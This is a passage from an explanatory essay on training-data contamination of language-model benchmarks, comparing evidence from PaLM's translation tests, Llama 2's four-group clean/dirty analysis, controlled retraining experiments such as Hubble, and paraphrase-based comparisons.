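That is a good reply to the idea of exact cancellation, but a shift can be close to zero without it. If a rule flags 20 percent of a benchmark and memorization adds 5 points to the score on flagged items, the shift stays within 1 point if those items are 0 to 10 points harder than the clean ones. If the rule flags half of the benchmark, they have to be 3 to 7 points harder, which is a much bigger coincidence, so the reply is convincing only for benchmarks with a large flagged share. It also assumes that the difference in difficulty varies randomly between benchmarks. If flagged items were usually harder for a common reason, such as their length, repeated near-cancellation would be less surprising.

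### Testing PaLM against Google Translate

The most direct test of this problem on PaLM is in *Prompting PaLM for Translation*, where David Vilar and colleagues at Google scored PaLM and Google Translate on the same test sentences. They understood from colleagues that Google Translate had no overlap with the test sets. If its score also fell on the clean sentences, memorised test items could not explain the drop.

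They used two measures of quality. BLEU counts how many runs of one to four words a translation shares with a human reference translation:

BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the translation's *n*-word runs that also occur in the reference, and *B* lowers the score if the translation is too short. BLEURT is a neural network trained on human ratings to score how close a translation is to the reference in meaning. A good translation that uses different words from the reference can score well on BLEURT and badly on BLEU. A model that reproduces a memorised reference should gain on both, but especially on BLEU.

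The researchers chose two older test sets with a lot of overlap, one from German into English (2016) and one from French into English (2014). They flagged a sentence if its English reference shared a run of 15 tokens with PaLM's training text. If the reference was shorter than that, the whole of it had to occur there. This flagged 19.7 percent of the German set and 30.8 percent of the French one. The BLEU scores were:

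| Test set | System | All sentences | Clean | Flagged | Clean minus full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | PaLM | 46.1 | 43.5 | 54.9 | −2.6 |
| German to English | Google Translate | 47.6 | 45.5 | 55.3 | −2.1 |
| French to English | PaLM | 43.0 | 41.3 | 45.4 | −1.7 |
| French to English | Google Translate | 43.1 | 42.1 | 44.8 | −1.0 |

PaLM scored 11.4 points higher on the flagged German sentences than on the clean ones. Google Translate also did better on the flagged sentences, by 9.8 points. Most of PaLM's gap therefore seems to come from the flagged sentences being easier to translate, rather than from memorisation.

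Subtracting Google Translate's shift from PaLM's leaves the part that difficulty doesn't explain. For German this is −2.6 − (−2.1) = −0.5 BLEU, and for French it is −0.7. By this estimate, difficulty accounts for about four-fifths of PaLM's apparent inflation in German and three-fifths in French. On BLEURT, PaLM gained 0.3 points from overlap in German and nothing in French. The researchers concluded that overlap of 20 to 30 percent could change the gap between two systems by up to 0.7 BLEU or 0.3 BLEURT.

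The researchers could not explain why the flagged sentences were easier. Length wasn't the reason, since the clean and flagged sentences were about equally long. The difference may come from the older test sets, which include English sentences that were translated into German or French and that the system has to translate back. The English originals were news articles, so they were likely to be on the web, and translated text tends to be easier for machines than text written by native speakers.

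The subtraction works only if the flagged sentences are easier by the same amount for both systems. PaLM was trained mostly on English, so it might be especially good at producing natural English news prose and gain more on these sentences without having memorised any of them. But if Google Translate had been trained on some of the test sentences, the estimate would be too low. The remaining effects are also small compared with ordinary variation. On a newer German test set, five PaLM runs with different examples in the prompt ranged from 38.0 to 38.5 BLEU. The choice of examples probably affects clean and full scores in similar ways, so much of this variation should cancel out, but the paper gives no error margins for the shifts.

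The test also covers only a mild kind of leak. The researchers searched only for the English side because they assumed that PaLM's training text contained few translated pairs. Briakou and colleagues later found many such pairs, though not necessarily from the test sets.

Retraining experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues show that a leak raises scores much more when it includes both sides of each pair. They compared a leaked 2023 test with a 2024 control test that the models had not seen. With complete pairs, the average gain was up to 26 BLEU points larger on the leaked test than on the control, so the models had not simply become better translators. With only one side of each pair, the gains on the two tests were about the same. PaLM's small benefit is therefore what one would expect from one-sided overlap, and we can infer little from it about the effect of leaked pairs.

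For the ten English benchmarks, the later accounts describe no comparison with a model that had not seen the test items. PaLM's worst English result, −3.5 points, could mostly reflect a difference in difficulty between the clean and flagged items, as the German result did. If the flagged items were harder, the result could instead understate how much contamination inflated the score.

### Llama 2's four groups

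Meta's Llama 2 team tried to make the comparison more demanding. Its limits of 20 and 80 percent define not only a clean and a dirty group but four overlapping ones:

| Group | Contaminated tokens | Expected score if leaks help |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Under 20% | Below average |
| Not clean | 20% or more | Above average |
| Not dirty | Under 80% | Below average |
| Dirty | 80% or more | Above average |

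Every item belongs to two of the four groups, and all four had to differ clearly from the average in the expected direction. A few lucky answers in a small "dirty" group aren't enough to meet this standard, because the large "not dirty" group must also score clearly below average.

These are the scores, in percent, on the two benchmarks that passed, for the largest and smallest Llama 2 models:

| Benchmark | Model | Clean | Not dirty | All items | Not clean | Dirty |
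|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70B | 80.0 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 89.5 | 92.2 |
| HellaSwag | 7B | 70.5 | 72.4 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| MMLU humanities | 70B | 62.2 | 62.7 | 65.3 | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| MMLU humanities | 7B | 40.8 | 41.1 | 42.9 | 54.9 | 56.9 |

The 70B model scored 2.5 points lower on the clean part of HellaSwag than on the full benchmark, and 3.1 points lower on the clean part of MMLU humanities. PaLM 540B's largest drop was 3.5 points. Meta's team regarded drops of this size as signs of contamination, while PaLM's team treated its own as unimportant. Part of the reason is that Meta's team also looked at the dirty items, where the 70B model scored 12 points higher than on the clean ones for HellaSwag and 24 points higher for MMLU humanities.

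The four conditions are not fully independent. "Not clean" is everything outside the clean group, so if one scores below average, the other has to score above it. The same is true of "dirty" and "not dirty". The method therefore makes two comparisons, at two different limits, and requires both to be statistically clear.

Requiring the scores of all four groups to deviate as expected protects against chance but not against selection bias. If easier items overlap more with the web, scores will rise steadily with overlap and all four groups will meet that requirement, even if the model has memorised nothing.

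In MMLU humanities, the dirty items may be easier than the clean ones. The “humanities” category includes about 600 high-school history questions, most of which quote a passage from a historical document. The team classed a humanities item as dirty only if it had a matching run of at least 50 tokens, which is much more likely for a long quotation from a public document than for a short philosophy question. If many of the 520 dirty items were history questions, the dirty group would consist largely of high-school material, while the clean group would contain most of the professional law questions, which are harder. The model would then do better on the dirty items whether or not it had seen their answers.

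Comparing the two model sizes doesn't show whether models score higher on dirty items because they memorised them or because the items are easier. On HellaSwag, the gap between dirty and clean items is slightly larger for the 7B model (13.2 points) than for the 70B model (12.2), as one might expect if the dirty items are easier. But the larger model had less room to improve. As a share of the clean items each model got wrong, the gap is 61 percent for the 70B model and 45 percent for the 7B model, which fits memorisation better.

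### When clean items have leaked too

Jiang and colleagues sorted the test items from their retraining experiment, where they knew how much the leaks had helped, into Llama 2's four groups. Inserting the items with their answers had raised the F1 score on SQuAD from 9.07 to 11.45 out of 100. F1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

Because they also scored the model without the inserted items, each group can serve as its own control. The table adds their results for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, with an automatic quality score converted to a 100-point scale:

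| Benchmark | Test items inserted? | Clean group | Dirty group | Dirty minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | No | 9.09 | 9.24 | +0.15 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 9.92 | 10.21 | +0.29 |
| News summaries | No | 57.4 | 59.6 | +2.1 |
| News summaries | Yes | 65.0 | 69.8 | +4.8 |

On SQuAD, the contaminated model's scores on clean and dirty items differ by only 0.29 points, which is less than the standard deviation of its overall score across repeated training runs (0.58). A team that had only the finished model would have concluded that contamination made no difference.

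The labels were wrong, because the researchers had inserted the "clean" items into the corpus too. The labels can only have reflected fragments of the items elsewhere in the corpus, and even by that measure the groups were not very different. The clean SQuAD items had 67 percent of their tokens in matching runs, and the dirty ones had 97 percent. The experiment therefore shows how wrong labels can hide inflated scores, but it doesn't show that a comparison with correct labels would fail.

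The news summaries show selection bias as well. The model trained without the inserted items already scored 2.1 points higher on the dirty articles than on the clean ones. The dirty articles may have been easier to summarise, or their fragments in the ordinary corpus may have helped a little. In the contaminated model, the gap grew to 4.8 points, but insertion had raised the average score by about 10 points. Comparing the two models on the same articles gives a much better estimate of the leak's effect than comparing clean and dirty articles within one model. Between the two models, the clean group gained 7.5 points and the dirty group 10.2.

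### Deciding at random which items leak

Researchers can remove most selection bias by choosing at random which items to put into the training text. The leaked and unleaked items then differ in difficulty only by chance. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, did this with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They randomly assigned test items from benchmarks including HellaSwag, PIQA and MMLU to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training text. They also trained a second version of each model on the same corpus without the insertions, after removing documents that already contained the inserted texts.

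In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and PopQA (a set of factual questions). The 8-billion-parameter model memorised from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model, and training on 500 billion tokens weakened the effect.

This seems to conflict with the experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues, where scores hardly changed until the training text contained more than about ten copies of the test. Their models were much smaller, but answer length probably matters too. A MATH solution can run to almost 2,000 tokens, which a model has to reproduce without going wrong, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores fell as solutions got longer. PaLM's ten benchmarks mostly require a few words or a choice between options, so the Hubble results are a better guide to them.

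Most of the benefit was on the leaked items. On items with no copies, the models with insertions generally did no better than the matching models without them, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some HellaSwag tests. This supports the clean-versus-full comparison, which misses any help that spreads to the clean items. Fine-tuning on the MuSR murder mysteries did produce help that spread this way, but a few leaked items in a large corpus apparently don't.

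However, two results from the Hubble experiments complicate the comparison. WinoGrande is a larger benchmark modeled on the Winograd pronoun puzzles, and its items come in pairs that differ by a few words and have opposite answers. After training on one item of a pair, models did worse on the other than on items they had never seen. They also did worse on leaked items when the test used a different format from the leaked copy. When the leaked copy was multiple-choice and the test was fill-in-the-blank, accuracy even fell as the number of copies rose.

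Leaks can therefore lower a score. If PaLM had seen Winograd items in another format, or only one item of each pair, it might have done worse on the flagged items, which would have put the clean score above the full score. A positive difference on Winograd or WSC would then be a sign of contamination. This is only a possibility, because the results come from much smaller models, but it weakens the argument that PaLM's positive differences must have come from chance or difficulty.

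The other problem is that items can be related. ELLie, a test of sentences with missing words, has many items that share a first sentence. When the researchers randomly put only some of these items into the training text, the models scored above 50 percent on the items left out, while their twins scored close to zero. The researchers decided they couldn't use ELLie to compare different numbers of copies. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates, or questions whose text gave away the answer to another question, in all the commonly used benchmarks they examined. They filtered out the near-duplicates before running their experiments, which isn't done for an ordinary clean subset.

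### How large the effect is when the groups are comparable

Bordt and colleagues divided questions from seven benchmarks into groups with the same mix of benchmarks, so that no group could be easier merely because it contained more of an easy test. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the experiment with a model of about the same size and much more training data:

| Experiment | Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Advantage of questions seen 4 times | Advantage of questions seen 144 times |
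|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues | 1.6 billion | 20 | 15.6 points | 43.3 points |
| *Train Once, Answer All* | 1.5 billion | 140 | About 1 point | 19 points |

The question format also differed, but the gap is probably mainly due to the second model being trained on far more fresh text, which made it forget the questions. Larger model size, by contrast, increases the advantage from contamination. When Bordt and colleagues trained models on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies gave an advantage of 5 points to a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points to one with 1.6 billion.

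They also added four copies of each of four complete benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model. Its scores rose by 17 points on average. A difference in difficulty can't explain the rise, since the questions were the same before and after. After 13 percent of the remaining training, 87 percent of the gain had disappeared.

These trends suggest that PaLM would have been more sensitive to leaks than the experimental models. It had about 65 times as many parameters as the larger Hubble model, but only 1.6 times as many training tokens as that model's longest run. That is a large extrapolation, and Kocyigit and colleagues warn that the effect may not keep growing beyond the 8 billion parameters they tested. Still, the experiments give no reason to assume that PaLM was too large, or trained on too much text, for leaked answers to matter.

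Even carefully built groups can differ in difficulty. In its test of forgetting, *Train Once, Answer All* reports a lasting effect for questions repeated 144 times and for those repeated only four times, but not for those repeated an intermediate number of times. Since more copies should not have less effect, the researchers suspected that the questions in the four-copy group were a little easier.

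Chance alone can produce a small difference. With 8,000 questions in the four-copy group, 10,000 held out and scores of about 50 percent, the standard error of the gap between the two groups' scores is about 0.75 points. PaLM's benchmarks were mostly smaller, and a text-matching rule sorted their items, which gives more reason to suspect a difference in difficulty.

### Comparing an item with its own paraphrase

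Researchers can't randomly assign contamination to a finished model, but they can hold difficulty roughly constant by testing the model on each item and on a paraphrase of it. A model that has memorised the wording should do better on the original. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) applies this method to 47 public models. To find out how much contamination the method can detect, the researchers first tried it on 74 versions of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned under known conditions. Some were trained on the original test, some on a paraphrased test, and some only on the legitimate training questions.

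They found that contamination mostly raised the public models' scores by similar amounts, so it rarely changed which model ranked higher, and they could detect the exceptions.

The method needs no access to the training text, so it avoids the problem of wrong labels and most of the problem of difficulty. But a model that memorised the original question may also do well on the paraphrase, and the comparison would then understate contamination. The evidence on this is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on reworded questions made them far better at answering the originals. In the Hubble experiments, where the leaked text was a small part of the corpus, models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions failed to answer the originals. PaLM's training was more like the Hubble set-up, so a paraphrase test might have worked on it, although a model of its size may be better at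 recognising a reworded question.
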